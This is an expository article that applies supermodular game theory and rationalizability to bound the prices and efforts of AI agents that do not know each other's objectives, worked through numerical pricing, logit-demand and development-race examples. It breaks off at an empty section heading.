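# Bounding the joint behaviour of AI agents that are unsure of each other's objectives, using monotone comparative statics

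## The problem and the game theory it needs

Game theory is the study of decisions whose results depend on what other decision-makers do. Game theorists usually predict behaviour by looking for an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. Monotone comparative statics is a more modest method for working out which way the best choice moves when circumstances change. Under the right conditions, it also gives the highest and lowest choices that reasoning players could make, but it doesn't predict where between them the players will settle.

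A bound like that is attractive for AI agents, meaning software that acts for someone with little supervision, for example by setting prices or placing bids. Different companies build and instruct these agents, so one agent often cannot know what another is trying to achieve. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) lists as an open question whether such agents call for new equilibrium concepts, and adds that their preferences might change during a game and that people might try to reprogram them. The problem is to find what can be guaranteed about the joint behaviour of several AI agents when nobody can say which equilibrium they will reach and each is unsure what the others want.

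### Games, best responses and equilibria

A game consists of players, a set of choices for each player, and a payoff for each player that depends on everyone's choices. In the stag hunt, for example, two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. If both choose the stag, each gets 4. A hunter who chooses the hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 1. These payoffs come from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026). An AI agent's payoff is whatever number its behaviour tends to increase, and saying that an agent "wants" something is shorthand for this.

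A best response is the choice that gives an agent its highest expected payoff, given what it believes the others will do. The best response to a stag hunter is to hunt the stag, for a payoff of 4 rather than 3, and the best response to a hare hunter is to hunt the hare, for a payoff of 3 rather than 1. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which each is a best response to the others. If neither hunter randomises, the stag hunt has two equilibria, one in which both hunt the stag and one in which both hunt the hare.

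This already makes prediction difficult, because predicting that they will play an equilibrium leaves open which one. *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior* (Bernheim, 1984) uses an example from Thomas Schelling to show how serious the difficulty is. Two people must meet in New York without having agreed on a place. Two natives will probably both go to Grand Central Station, and two tourists to the Empire State Building. But a native meeting a tourist has no obvious place to go if each knows the other's habits. Two AI agents from different developers could easily be in the same position.

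Proofs that agents converge don't remove the problem. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) gives conditions under which language-model agents that interact repeatedly eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium, even when they don't know the payoffs at first and each sees only its own. But the result doesn't guarantee which equilibrium, so we need something else to determine whether the hunters come home with a stag or two hares.

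### Two AI pricing agents

Suppose two AI agents each set the price of one product, for two different sellers. The number of units each seller sells is 10, minus its own price, plus its rival's price. Each seller's cost per unit is between 0 and 4, and each agent knows only its own seller's cost. Prices can be anywhere between 0 and 30. This example adapts the set-up in van Sloun (2025), *Rationalizability and Monotonocity in Games with Incomplete Information*, by replacing the two firms with AI agents and the algebraic symbols with specific numbers.

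Write p for the agent's own price, c for its own cost and r for the rival price it expects on average. Its expected profit is the margin on each unit times the expected number of units:

(p − c) × (10 − p + r)

The average r is all the agent needs here. The rival's price enters profit in a straight line, so a guess of "12 or 16, equally likely" has the same effect as a firm guess of 14. Now raise p very slightly. The agent earns the increase on each of the 10 − p + r units it sells, and it loses the margin p − c on the sales it drives away. The best price is the one at which the two effects cancel, so that 10 − p + r = p − c, and therefore

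p = (10 + c + r) / 2

Profit falls on either side of this price, so each belief has exactly one best response. An agent with a cost of 2 charges 11 if it expects a rival price of 10, and 14 if it expects 16. The agent raises its price by half a unit for each extra unit of expected rival price or of its own cost.

If both agents had a cost of 2 and both knew it, the only Nash equilibrium would be a price of 12 each, since (10 + 2 + 12) / 2 = 12. Each would sell 10 units and make a profit of 100. So with known costs, the pricing game doesn't have the stag hunt's problem of multiple equilibria. The difficulty arises when costs are private. An agent that overestimates its rival's cost expects the rival to charge more, so it charges more itself, and a rival that foresees this has a reason to charge more too.

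### Complements and substitutes

The prices in this example are strategic complements, which means that an agent gains more from doing more when the others do more. An agent with a cost of 2 that raises its price from 10 to 12 gains nothing if its rival charges 10, because its profit is 80 either way. If the rival charges 14, the same move raises the agent's profit by 8, from 112 to 120. With strategic substitutes, an agent gains less from doing more when the others do more. The standard case is two firms choosing how much to produce. When one produces more, the price falls and the other earns less from an extra unit.

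Whether two agents' choices are complements or substitutes depends on how one agent's action changes the other's gain from acting, not on how it changes the other's payoff. Suppose two AI agents can each check a shared dataset for an error. Finding the error adds 10 to both agents' payoffs, a check always finds it, and running a check subtracts 4 from the payoff of the agent that runs it. An agent then gains 6 by checking if the other does not, and loses 4 by checking if the other does. The choices are therefore substitutes, even though one agent's check never hurts the other and often helps it. *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) models an arms race in which a country's return to additional arms rises with its foe's stock. Those choices are complements, even though neither country would welcome the other's build-up.

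In the introduction to the 2025 paper, van Sloun describes complements slightly incorrectly, as games in which a player's utility rises when an opponent increases their choice. That description would wrongly include the dataset example. The theorem's formal assumption is correctly about differences in utility.

The distinction can reverse a conclusion. *Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1983) introduced the two terms and found that firms whose choices are complements will deliberately underinvest in fixed costs. Earlier studies, which looked at the total profits of possible entrants rather than the marginal profits of established competitors, had stressed excess capacity.

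### What reasoning alone rules out

Bernheim asked what players could choose if we assume only that they reason well, not that they reach equilibrium. An agent chooses without seeing the others' choices, so we can require at most that some consistent set of beliefs would justify its choice. A choice is rationalizable if it survives the repeated removal of choices that are not best responses to any belief about the others' remaining choices.

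In the pricing game, the best-response formula gives a price of at least 5 (no cost, expected rival price 0) and at most 22 (a cost of 4, expected rival price 30). No belief justifies a price of 25, so the first round eliminates it. An agent that knows its rival also reasons this way can then ignore rival prices below 5 or above 22, which rules out more of its own prices, and so on.

A strategy that survives elimination need not be an equilibrium choice. Bernheim gives a game in which each of two players has four strategies and the only equilibrium is for both to play their second. The first and third strategies are also rationalizable, because a consistent loop of conjectures about each other's conjectures supports them, and only the fourth is eliminated. If the players stick to their first and third strategies and are equally good at outguessing each other, they average 3.5 each, against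 3 in the equilibrium, so it would be hard to call their choices irrational.

A choice is point rationalizable if it is rationalizable using only beliefs that assign a single definite choice to each opponent, or to each type of opponent if opponents differ in some hidden way. For example, an agent can believe that a rival with a cost of 3 will charge 13, but not that it will charge either 13 or 15. This restriction makes no difference in the pricing game, because only the average expected price matters. Every equilibrium without randomising consists of point rationalizable choices, so an interval that contains all of those choices also contains all of those equilibria. The interval is therefore a valid bound whichever of them the agents reach.

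In some games, different versions of the removal procedure can give different results. Apt's *The Many Faces of Rationalizability* gives the example of a price war in which the firm with the lower price takes the whole market. One common version of the procedure leaves both firms with only the price 50. Another also removes 50, because 49 does better against it, and leaves no prices. This happens because many rival prices have no best response, since a firm wants to undercut its rival by as little as possible and there is no smallest amount. Apt shows that the versions give the same result whenever every belief has a best response. Closed ranges of choices and continuous payoffs guarantee this, and the pricing agents have both.

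### Parameters and how to compare beliefs about them

An agent's parameter is the private number that determines its objective. For the pricing agents, this is the unit cost. Each agent knows its own parameter and has a probability distribution over the other's. For example, it may believe that its rival's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 4.

Finding the highest and lowest prices that beliefs can justify requires a way to rank one belief as higher than another. Under first-order stochastic dominance, one distribution dominates another if, for every threshold, it gives at least as high a probability of exceeding that threshold. For example, a belief that spreads the rival's cost evenly between 2 and 4 dominates one that spreads it evenly between 0 and 4. The chance of a cost above 3 is a half under the first belief and a quarter under the second, and the first is never less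 likely to exceed a threshold. Many pairs of beliefs can't be ranked this way. A belief that the cost is certainly 2 gives a higher chance of a cost above 1 than a belief that it is equally likely to be 0 or 4, but a lower chance of a cost above 3, so neither dominates. The ranking matters in the pricing game because a higher-cost rival charges more, and an agent that expects to face a higher price charges more itself.

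### Where the results come from

In 1979 Topkis studied supermodular games, in which choices are ordered, each agent's own choice variables reinforce one another, and the gain from a higher choice never falls as the others choose higher. He showed that each agent's best responses rise with the others' choices, and that there is a largest and a smallest equilibrium. Vives (1990) analysed the order structure of the equilibria without the usual requirement that payoffs be quasiconcave (roughly, single-peaked), and extended the approach to private information. In the same year Milgrom and Roberts proved that the largest and smallest equilibria also bound the rationalizable choices and the eventual outcome of many learning processes. Most later work on private information assumed that everyone knows the distribution from which the parameters are drawn. Van Sloun assumed only that each agent's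 belief lies in a given set, which may contain one belief, every possible belief, or anything in between.

Researchers are still extending the theory. *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games* (2026) derives bounds that depend on where play starts and cover only the equilibria players can reach from there. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) studies players who partly overlook how others' choices depend on private information, and finds that in supermodular games equilibrium and rationalizability still give the same bounds.

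Almost all of this work is about firms, depositors, governments and the like. Van Sloun's two worked examples are both pairs of firms, one pair setting prices and the other quantities. The closest application to AI agents is a passage in Garrido-Merchán that treats supermodular games as a training problem. If all agents start at their lowest actions and repeatedly best respond, and then do the same from their highest actions, the two end points bracket every equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán suggests using this for coverage, investment and adoption tasks. The passage assumes that agents know how to best respond to one another, and it does not deal with private objectives. *Collaborating with GenAI* (2025) also uses a supermodular game, to model effort in work shared with generative AI, but it is about incentives rather than the range of what AI agents might do. Nobody seems to have applied van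 Sloun's bound to AI agents, so this use of it is a proposal that still needs testing.

Milgrom and Roberts warn that even where the theory applies, its bounds are sometimes too wide to exclude anything. This happens in the stag hunt. The hunters' choices are complements, with the stag as the higher choice, and the two equilibria are the lowest and highest combinations of choices available to them.

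### What a bound rests on

A bound on AI agents needs assumptions about payoffs, beliefs, reasoning and timing, and it makes sense to check them in that order. The payoffs must make the agents' choices reinforce one another, or else consistently work against one another. This takes a line of calculus to check for the pricing formula, but it is harder to check for an agent whose objective came from training and was never written down. For beliefs, someone has to state which distributions over the others' parameters each agent might hold. The parameters must also stay fixed during the game, an assumption that fails if an owner reprograms an agent partway through.

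The theory assumes that each agent best responds to its beliefs, expects the others to do the same, expects them to expect this, and so on. Bernheim proved that a long enough finite chain of this reasoning narrows the possible strategies almost as far as an infinite chain would, but he doubted that real players reason deeply enough for the result to be useful. A trained AI agent may not reason this way at all.

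The theory assumes that each agent chooses once, without seeing what the others chose, and this timing assumption may be the easiest to overlook. Players who know they will meet again are playing a larger game, as Bernheim points out, and what they do in each round may have little to do with the equilibrium of a single round. A pricing agent that reads its rival's price every morning and responds by noon is playing this larger game.

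## Checking that the agents' choices reinforce one another

To bound what a group of AI agents will do, an analyst must first decide which of each agent's choices count as higher. The analyst then checks for increasing differences, Topkis's condition that an agent's gain from a higher choice never falls as the others choose higher. This is quick for the two pricing agents, because prices are already numbers. It takes longer for an agent that chooses several things at once or writes a plan, and some standard models of demand don't satisfy the condition.

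### Putting choices in order

The theory needs each agent's choices to form a lattice, which is an ordered set in which any two choices have a join (the lowest choice at least as high as both) and a meet (the highest choice no higher than either). The join of the prices 11 and 14 is 14, and their meet is 11. If an agent sets a price and a delivery speed, the pairs (11, 5) and (14, 2) can't be ranked, since each is higher in one respect. They still have a join, (14, 5), and a meet, (11, 2), so the pairs form a lattice. The choices don't have to be numbers. Yildiz (2010), in *14.126 Lecture Notes on Supermodular Games*, gives the example of all the subsets of a set, where one subset is higher than another if it contains it. The join of two subsets is their union, and the meet is their overlap. An AI agent makes this kind of choice when it selects which tools to switch on.

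A budget can prevent an agent's set of choices from being a lattice. If an agent has at most one hour of computing time for two tasks, it can give the whole hour to either task, but the join of those two choices is an hour on each, which exceeds the budget. Reversing the order for one task, so that less time on it counts as higher, fixes this. The fix fails with three or more tasks because a shared budget links all of them, and Yildiz shows that a lattice of this sort can only be defined by limits that link two quantities at a time.

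The lattice must also be complete, meaning that every collection of choices, however large, has a join and a meet within the set. If each choice is a single number, a closed and bounded range is enough.

### The condition on payoffs

A payoff function f is supermodular if, for any two choices x and y,

f(join of x and y) + f(meet of x and y) ≥ f(x) + f(y)

Suppose an agent can switch on two features. It earns 0 with neither, 1 with either alone and 3 with both. The payoff is supermodular because 3 + 0 is more than 1 + 1. Equivalently, the second feature adds 2 when the first is on and only 1 when it is off. If the agent sets a single number, supermodularity holds automatically, because the join and meet of any two numbers are just the two numbers themselves. The only condition left to check is increasing differences between the agent's number and everyone else's.

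Topkis showed that a smooth payoff is supermodular exactly when the cross-derivative for every pair of different variables is at least zero. This test doesn't restrict the second derivative in any single variable, so a payoff can have several peaks and still pass. In a game, each agent's payoff has to pass the test for every pair of that agent's own variables, and for every pair that combines one of them with another agent's variable.

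The pricing agent's profit is (p − c) × (10 − p + r), where p is its price, c its cost and r its rival's price. Differentiating with respect to r gives p − c, and differentiating that with respect to p gives 1. Differentiating profit with respect to c and then p also gives 1. The profit therefore has increasing differences in p and r, and in p and c. Van Sloun uses these two derivatives to show that the bounds apply to the pricing game with private costs. Games with three or more agents must also meet a condition on third derivatives.

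Checking this doesn't require calculus if the agents choose from a short list. If each has eleven possible prices, it takes 100 comparisons per agent to check that the gain from raising its own price by one step never falls when the rival's price rises by one step. Larger steps don't need separate checks because they are sums of these small ones.

Topkis's result that best responses rise with the others' choices, known as his monotonicity theorem, follows from increasing differences. For one-dimensional choices the proof takes a few lines. Let x be a best response when the others choose t, and let y be a best response when they choose something higher, t′. Suppose that the best response has fallen, so that y is less than x. Then

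f(x, t′) − f(y, t′) ≥ f(x, t) − f(y, t) ≥ 0

The first inequality follows from increasing differences, and the second holds because x is a best response to t. So x does at least as well as y against t′. If there is only one best response to t′, this is a contradiction. If there are ties, x must also be a best response to t′, and y to t. In both cases, neither the highest nor the lowest best response ever falls.

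For choices with several dimensions, the theorem compares sets of best responses. Set A is higher than set B if, for any a in A and b in B, the join of a and b is in A and their meet is in B. This definition comes from Yildiz (2024), in *Supermodular Games*. The 2010 notes give a stricter definition, which requires every member of A to be at least as high as every member of B, but their own example contradicts it.

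The proof doesn't rely on continuity or single-peaked profits, so it covers agents that choose between three subscription tiers as well as agents that can charge any price. But it assumes that the range of choices available to one agent doesn't shift down when the others choose higher actions. If a marketplace lowered one seller's price cap whenever the other seller raised its price, the result could fail even if profits met the proof's other conditions.

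### The order is part of the model

Whether a game is supermodular can depend on how the analyst describes the choices. Milgrom and Roberts extend their arms race over many periods. Each country's benefit rises with its lead in weapons, at a diminishing rate, and its cost of new weapons rises faster the more it builds in one period. The game is supermodular if a country chooses its stock of weapons in each period, but not if it chooses how much to invest in each period.

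The difference comes from how each country's own choices interact. A larger stock this year makes a larger stock next year cheaper to reach, because less remains to be built. But investment this year makes investment next year less valuable, because the weapons already bought will still be around. For AI developers racing over several years, this suggests measuring accumulated capability rather than annual spending.

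Reversing the order of one player's choices can also make a game of substitutes pass the test, which requires cross-derivatives of at least zero. In a Cournot duopoly, for example, two firms each choose how much to produce. If the price is 10 minus total output and there are no costs, the first firm earns q₁ × (10 − q₁ − q₂). The cross-derivative is −1, so the game fails. But if we treat a smaller output as a higher choice for the second firm, by writing its choice as s = −q₂, the cross-derivative with respect to q₁ and s is +1 for both firms' profits, and the game passes.

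The same approach works for the two agents that can each check a shared dataset for errors. Let checking be the higher choice for the first agent and not checking the higher choice for the second. Checking is worth more to the first agent when the second does not check, so the first agent's gain from checking now rises with the second agent's choice. The second agent's gain from not checking also rises, from −6 if the first does not check to 4 if it does.

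This trick fails when three agents are all substitutes for one another. We can only keep or reverse each agent's order, so at least two of the three orders will point the same way, and those two agents will still be substitutes. Yildiz states that a Cournot game with more than two firms can't be made supermodular.

A more unusual order doesn't seem to help either. *A Characterization of Strategic Complementarities* (Echenique, 2001) shows that, with some qualifications, a game with a single equilibrium has strategic complementarities under some order exactly when repeated best responses never cycle. With three firms, the same price rule and no costs, they do cycle. If all three firms start at 0, each best responds with 5. Each firm's two rivals then produce 10 between them, so each best responds with 0, and the cycle starts again.

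Echenique's other main result is that, again with some qualifications, every game with more than one equilibrium has complementarities under some order. An analyst who already knows the equilibria can therefore nearly always find an order that works, but finding one is very little help in predicting how the agents will behave. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in *Strategic complementarity in games*, accept that most games qualify if the order can be chosen after the equilibria are known, but add that this isn't very useful in practice. It is more sensible to fix the order from what the actions mean, before computing any equilibrium.

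### When only the logarithm passes

Linear demand, in which sales change by a fixed amount for each unit of price, is unusually convenient. Another common model is logit demand, in which buyers choose between rival products with probabilities that depend on the prices. Suppose 100 buyers choose between two AI sellers, and an agent that charges p against a rival price of r sells

100 / (1 + e^(p − r))

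units, where e is about 2.718. At equal prices each sells 50. Suppose also that the agent has no costs. If its rival charges 1, raising its own price from 4 to 5 cuts its profit from 19 to 9, a loss of 10. If the rival charges 2, the same increase cuts its profit from 48 to 24, a loss of 24. The gain from a higher price has fallen as the rival's price rose, so the payoff doesn't have increasing differences.

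In proportional terms, however, the agent loses less from the increase when the rival charges more. It keeps 47% of its profit if the rival charges 1, and 50% if the rival charges 2. Proportional changes are differences in logarithms, and the logarithm of logit profit does have increasing differences. A function whose logarithm has increasing differences is called log-supermodular.

Milgrom and Roberts show that log profits have increasing differences whenever the elasticity of demand, the percentage of sales lost for a 1% price increase, doesn't rise as rivals raise their prices. This covers linear and logit demand and several other standard forms. Topkis's argument is more direct because it uses profits themselves. It extends to any demand function that has increasing differences, but Milgrom and Roberts remark that linear demand is the only commonly studied example.

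Vives (2007) points out in *Games of Strategic Complementarities* that taking logs of profit doesn't change an agent's best response to a known rival price, because the price with the highest profit also has the highest log profit. Taking logs also preserves dominance, since a price that earns more than another against every rival price also has a higher log profit against every rival price. A dominated price has a lower expected profit than the price that dominates it, whatever the agent believes about its rival. Bounds found by repeatedly removing dominated choices are therefore valid in the original game, even for agents with uncertain beliefs.

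Taking logs stops helping when the agent averages over its beliefs, because the logarithm of an average isn't the average of the logarithms. The problem can be severe for the logit sellers. Suppose the rival is equally likely to have low or high costs, and the agent expects a low-cost rival to charge 0 and a high-cost rival to charge 10. The agent's best price is about 8.0. A rival that charges 0 would take nearly all the buyers whatever the agent did, so the agent sets its price for the high-cost rival.

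Now suppose the agent expects the low-cost rival to charge 6, with everything else unchanged. The new belief about the rival's price first-order stochastically dominates the old one, yet the agent's best price drops to about 5.8. Competing with a low-cost rival is now worthwhile, so the agent accepts a lower margin against a high-cost rival.

Theorems like van Sloun's derive the highest justifiable choice from the highest belief alone. If these two beliefs were the only ones the agent might hold, that method would give an upper bound of 5.8, even though an agent with the lower belief would charge 8.0. The theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes increasing differences in *expected* payoff, which logit profit doesn't have. The bound from dominance alone still holds. The best response is about 1.3 to a rival price known to be 0 and just over 8 to one known to be 10, and both 5.8 and 8.0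 lie in that range. But this bound can't take into account how likely each rival price is, so in general it will be wider.

With two agents, averaging over possible rivals preserves increasing differences if the payoff itself has them. An agent's gain from a higher price then rises with the rival's price, so its average gain can't fall when the distribution of the rival's price is replaced by one that dominates it. Vives and Vravosinos warn that averaging may not preserve weaker, ordinal versions of the condition. One of these is single crossing, which requires only that if an agent prefers a higher choice when others choose low, it still prefers it when they choose high. Single crossing can hold against each possible rival but fail for the average over them.

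*Monotone Comparative Statics Under Uncertainty* (Athey 2002) offers a way to keep the log condition. In the version that Yildiz teaches, the best choice rises with the belief if the payoff is log-supermodular and the beliefs are ordered by likelihood ratio. The second of two beliefs is higher in this order if the probability it gives to each rival price, divided by the probability the first gives to that price, never falls as the price rises. Moving probability directly from a price of 0 to a price of 10 meets this condition. The change in the logit example does not, because the ratio is zero at a price of 0 and infinite at 6, then falls to 1 at 10.

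When costs are private, the agent's beliefs about the rival's prices must be ordered by likelihood ratio. Ordering its beliefs about the rival's costs that way wouldn't have prevented the failure in the example, where the agent's belief about the rival's cost stayed at fifty-fifty. For logit sellers, this ordering of beliefs about prices has to be checked again each time the range of possible rival prices changes.

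### Three interactions between AI agents

In price competition, profits under linear demand have increasing differences, meaning that a seller gains more from raising its price when its rival's price is higher. Under logit demand, the logs of profits have this property. Neither version holds in a market where the cheapest seller gets every buyer. Suppose ten buyers each use a shopping assistant that always picks the lowest price, and sellers have no costs. Raising a price from 5 to 6 changes a seller's profit by 0 if its rival charges 4, by −50 if the rival charges 5.5, and by +10 if the rival charges 7. The gain falls and then rises, so increasing differences fails. Single crossing also fails, because the increase does no harm when the rival charges 4 but lowers profit when the rival charges 5.5.

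When an agent prices several products, its own prices must also reinforce one another. Vives and Vravosinos note that with logit demand and several products per firm, neither profits nor log profits are supermodular in a firm's own prices. Best responses still rise with rivals' prices in that model, but proving this requires using the model's particular structure.

**Effort on a shared task.** Suppose one AI agent writes software and another tests it, and the value of the result depends on the product of their contributions. Yildiz analyses a partnership of this kind, in which an employer provides capital K and a worker provides labour L. They split an output of K^α × L^β equally, where α and β are positive and add up to less than 1, and each bears the cost of their own contribution. More labour makes extra capital more productive, so the cross-derivative of each payoff is positive whenever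 both contribute. The cost of an agent's own effort doesn't affect the cross-derivative, so it can have any shape.

Yildiz's partnership has two equilibria in which neither partner randomises, one where nobody contributes and one where both do. It also shows why the choices need an upper limit. Without one, every contribution is a best response to some contribution by the other partner, so the removal procedure removes nothing. Adding a limit lets the procedure remove everything above the equilibrium in which both contribute. A cap on each agent's computing time would set such a limit, though the remaining interval would still extend down to zero.

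The test fails if the agents' efforts substitute for each other. If the value to each agent is 10 times the square root of their total effort, an agent's first unit of effort is worth 10 when the other does nothing, but only about 4.1 when the other has already put in one unit. Two agents searching the same code for the same bug are probably closer to this case than to the partnership. Agents with a common goal can still fail the test. Milgrom and Roberts get a supermodular game among managers who all receive the firm's profit, but only because they assume that the profit function is supermodular.

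**Speed in a development race.** In the one-period version of the Milgrom and Roberts arms race, an agent's payoff is B(x − y) − C(x), where x is its speed and y is its rival's. The cross-derivative is −B″, so the agents' choices reinforce one another if B is concave, meaning each extra unit of lead is worth less than the one before. Each further unit an agent falls behind then reduces its payoff by more than the last, so it has more reason to speed up when its rival does.

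In a race for a single prize, by contrast, a faster rival can either increase or reduce an agent's gain from speeding up. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and an agent with speed x wins against a rival with speed y with probability 1 / (1 + e^(y − x)). Raising its speed from 1 to 2 adds 15 to its expected winnings if the rival's speed is 0, 23 if it is 1, and only 3 if it is 5. An agent that is far behind therefore has less reason to speed up as its rival pulls away. Milgrom and Roberts mention another race, Reinganum's model of firms competing to patent an innovation first, that is supermodular only after taking logs of the payoffs. Bounds from dominance still apply to that model, but averaging over beliefs about rivals would need a condition like Athey's.

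Shared danger can also change the sign of the cross-derivative. Suppose B(x − y) = 10(x − y) − (x − y)², with speeds low enough that a bigger lead is always worth having, and accidents reduce each agent's payoff by k(x + y)². The cross-derivative is then 2 − 2k, so the agents' speeds are complements if k is below 1 and substitutes if k is above 1. When they are substitutes, each agent has a reason to slow down if its rival speeds up. Whether a race between AI developers is a game of complements therefore depends partly on how much of the harm from accidents each developer expects to bear, which is hard to know from outside.

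### Text, plans and other actions without a natural order

A language-model agent often acts by writing text, and texts have no natural order from low to high. Sometimes, though, only a number in the text affects the payoffs. If two agents negotiate by email, for example, and their payoffs depend only on the price each finally offers, the analyst can treat the offers as the choices and ignore the rest of the text. This fails if the wording also affects the payoffs, because two messages with the same offer would then count as the same choice even though their payoffs differ.

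A plan can instead be treated as a set of steps. One plan is higher than another if it contains all of the other's steps and at least one more. The payoff test then requires that adding a step become no less valuable as the agent's own plan and the other agents' plans include more steps. Writing a test suite and setting up automatic testing would plausibly pass, but two alternative fixes for the same fault wouldn't. A cap on the number of steps is a form of budget, so it brings back the same problem. With at most two steps allowed, the plans {search, summarise} and {summarise, translate} have no join.

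A score from another model, for aggressiveness or effort, say, can be used to order the texts only if the payoffs have increasing differences in the score. A plausible label doesn't guarantee this. If the agents have only two options each, an order is easy to find. Echenique shows that, apart from knife-edge cases, a two-by-two game either has no equilibrium without randomising or has complementarities under some order.

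If no order fixed in advance passes the test, the analyst can still remove choices that no belief justifies, because that procedure doesn't need an order. But the analyst loses the shortcut of following only the highest and lowest choices. That rules the method out when the options are every possible email, though it hardly matters when there are only a handful.

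## Bounding play when every objective is known

Suppose both pricing agents have a cost of 2, and both know this and know that the other reasons well. The best response to an expected rival price of r is then 6 + r/2. No price can exceed 30, so neither agent has a reason to charge more than 6 + 15 = 21. Once each agent infers that the other will charge at most 21, neither has a reason to charge more than 6 + 10.5 = 16.5. The same reasoning, starting from the lowest possible price of 0, raises the lowest price worth charging to 6 and then to 9.

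| Round | Lowest price left | Highest price left | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 6 | 21 | 15 |
| 2 | 9 | 16.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 14.25 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 11.99 | 12.02 | 0.03 |

Each round halves the width of the interval, and both ends tend to 12, the equilibrium price. This follows without assuming that the agents would reach an equilibrium.

The demand formula in the example gives negative sales when an agent charges over 10 more than its rival. If sales stop at zero instead, profits no longer have increasing differences everywhere, but the table stays the same, because any price above 6 plus half the highest remaining rival price is still ruled out. Cutting such a price to that level raises profit against every remaining rival price at which the agent was making sales, and does not lower it against the rest.

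### The theorem

One choice strongly dominates another if it earns strictly more whatever the other players do. Suppose we remove every strongly dominated choice from a supermodular game, then every choice that has become strongly dominated as a result, and so on. Milgrom and Roberts proved (Theorem 5) that the surviving combinations of choices have a greatest and a least member, which may differ, and that both are Nash equilibria.

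In a supermodular game, if every agent makes its highest surviving choice, each of those choices is a best response to the others. This is surprising because nothing guarantees it in most games. In Bernheim's four-strategy game, for example, the first and third strategies survive even though neither is part of any equilibrium.

Besides the conditions from the previous section, the theorem requires payoffs to be bounded above and to meet a continuity condition. Both hold whenever each agent has finitely many choices.

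### Why it holds

The proof begins with a single round of removal. Suppose the others' remaining choices all lie between a lowest combination L and a highest combination H. Let b be an agent's greatest best response to H, and let z be any choice higher than b. Then for every combination x between L and H,

f(z, x) − f(b, x) ≤ f(z, H) − f(b, H) < 0

The first inequality follows from increasing differences. The second holds because z is higher than the greatest best response to H, so it isn't a best response to H. Therefore b strongly dominates z. In the first round of the pricing game, H is a rival price of 30 and b is 21. Against 30, a price of 25 earns 345 and a price of 21 earns 361. By the demand formula, this gap grows as the rival's price falls.

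If an agent sets several numbers at once, z may be higher than b in some respects and lower in others. Let m be the meet of z and b, which is z cut down to b wherever it exceeds b, and let j be their join. Then

f(z, x) − f(m, x) ≤ f(z, H) − f(m, H) ≤ f(j, H) − f(b, H) < 0

The middle step now uses supermodularity, and it follows that m strongly dominates z. The symmetric argument removes everything that isn't at least as high as the least best response to L. The round removes neither end point, because each is a best response to a combination that is still possible.

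Let H₀ be the combination of everyone's highest choices, H₁ the greatest best responses to H₀, H₂ the greatest best responses to H₁, and so on. H₁ is at or below H₀ because H₀ is the highest combination. By Topkis's monotonicity theorem, greatest best responses never rise when the others' choices fall, so H₂ is at or below H₁, and the sequence keeps falling or stops. The sequence of least best responses that starts from everyone's lowest choices keeps rising or stops. Both sequences have limits because the choices form a complete lattice.

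It remains to show that the upper limit, H*, is an equilibrium. Suppose some agent could gain by switching away from its choice in H*. By continuity, for large enough k, the agent would also gain by making the same switch from its choice in Hₖ₊₁ when the others play their choices in Hₖ. But its choice in Hₖ₊₁ is a best response to Hₖ, so no such gain is possible and H* is an equilibrium. Removal never eliminates an equilibrium choice, because that choice is always a best response to other choices that survive. So H* survives and nothing above it does. By the same argument, the lower limit is an equilibrium that survives, and nothing below it does.

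### What else the interval contains

Removing strongly dominated choices never eliminates a rationalizable choice, because a strongly dominated choice can't be a best response to any belief. It also keeps every choice that an agent makes with positive probability in a mixed-strategy equilibrium or a correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, agents condition their choices on private signals that may be related, and no agent gains by departing from what its signal recommends.

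All of these solutions therefore lie inside the interval. Its two end points are equilibria in which no agent randomises, and these are examples of every solution above, so none of the solutions has tighter bounds than the others. This is useful for studying AI agents, because an analyst often can't tell whether they randomise, react to a shared data feed or only reason about one another, and the bounds are the same in each case. A later section covers agents that learn.

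If the agents are interchangeable, for example because they are copies of one model with the same instructions and payoffs, the greatest and least equilibria are symmetric. An analyst can find both by looking only at cases where every agent does the same thing. If there is only one symmetric equilibrium, it is the only outcome that survives.

When each agent benefits from higher choices by the others, the greatest equilibrium is the best one for every agent and the least is the worst, as Vives and Vravosinos note in their survey. Sellers, for example, benefit from their rivals' high prices, so they all prefer the equilibrium at the upper bound on prices, which is the worst one for their customers.

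### When the two ends meet

The interval shrinks to a point if each agent's own choice affects its marginal payoff (its gain from a slightly higher choice) more than all the others' choices do together. The dominant-diagonal condition requires that, for every agent, the derivatives of its marginal payoff with respect to its own choice and each other agent's choice add up to a negative number everywhere. In the pricing game, the derivatives are −2 for the agent's own price and 1 for the other agent's, so the sum is −1.

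Milgrom and Roberts prove that this gives a single equilibrium by looking at the agent whose choice differs most between the greatest and least equilibria. This agent's marginal payoff can't be negative at the greatest equilibrium, or the agent would choose less, and it can't be positive at the least, or the agent would choose more. So it can't be lower at the greatest equilibrium than at the least. But if the two equilibria differed, the agent's own choice would rise at least as much as anyone else's from the least to the greatest. Because its own choice affects its marginal payoff more than all the others' combined, its marginal payoff would then fall. The two equilibria must therefore be the same.

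When payoffs are smooth and each agent chooses one number, the condition is roughly that the response slope is below 1. This slope is how far an agent's best response moves when the expected choices of all the others rise by one unit. It is one half for the pricing agents, so the width in the table halves each round.

Milgrom and Roberts also verify the condition for the logarithm of profit under logit demand. For the two logit sellers without costs, the log of profit is log p − log(1 + e^(p − r)) plus a constant. The sum of the two derivatives is −1/p², which is always negative, so the only equilibrium is for both to charge 2. Taking logs preserves dominance, so the same holds for the profits.

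The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With a third seller in the original pricing game, each agent sells 10 units, minus its own price, plus both rivals' prices. The best response to rival prices r₁ and r₂ is now (12 + r₁ + r₂)/2, and the condition fails because the sum of the derivatives is exactly zero. The lowest remaining price still rises from 0 to 6, 12, 18, 24 and then 30. The highest stays at 30, because the best response to two prices of 30 would be 36, which is above the cap. The only equilibrium has all three agents at 30.

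This bound is as tight as possible, but it only repeats the cap. With a cap of 50, all three would charge 50. When a computed bound is at the edge of the permitted range, it is worth checking whether that edge is a real limit on the agents or a number the analyst picked.

### When the interval is everything

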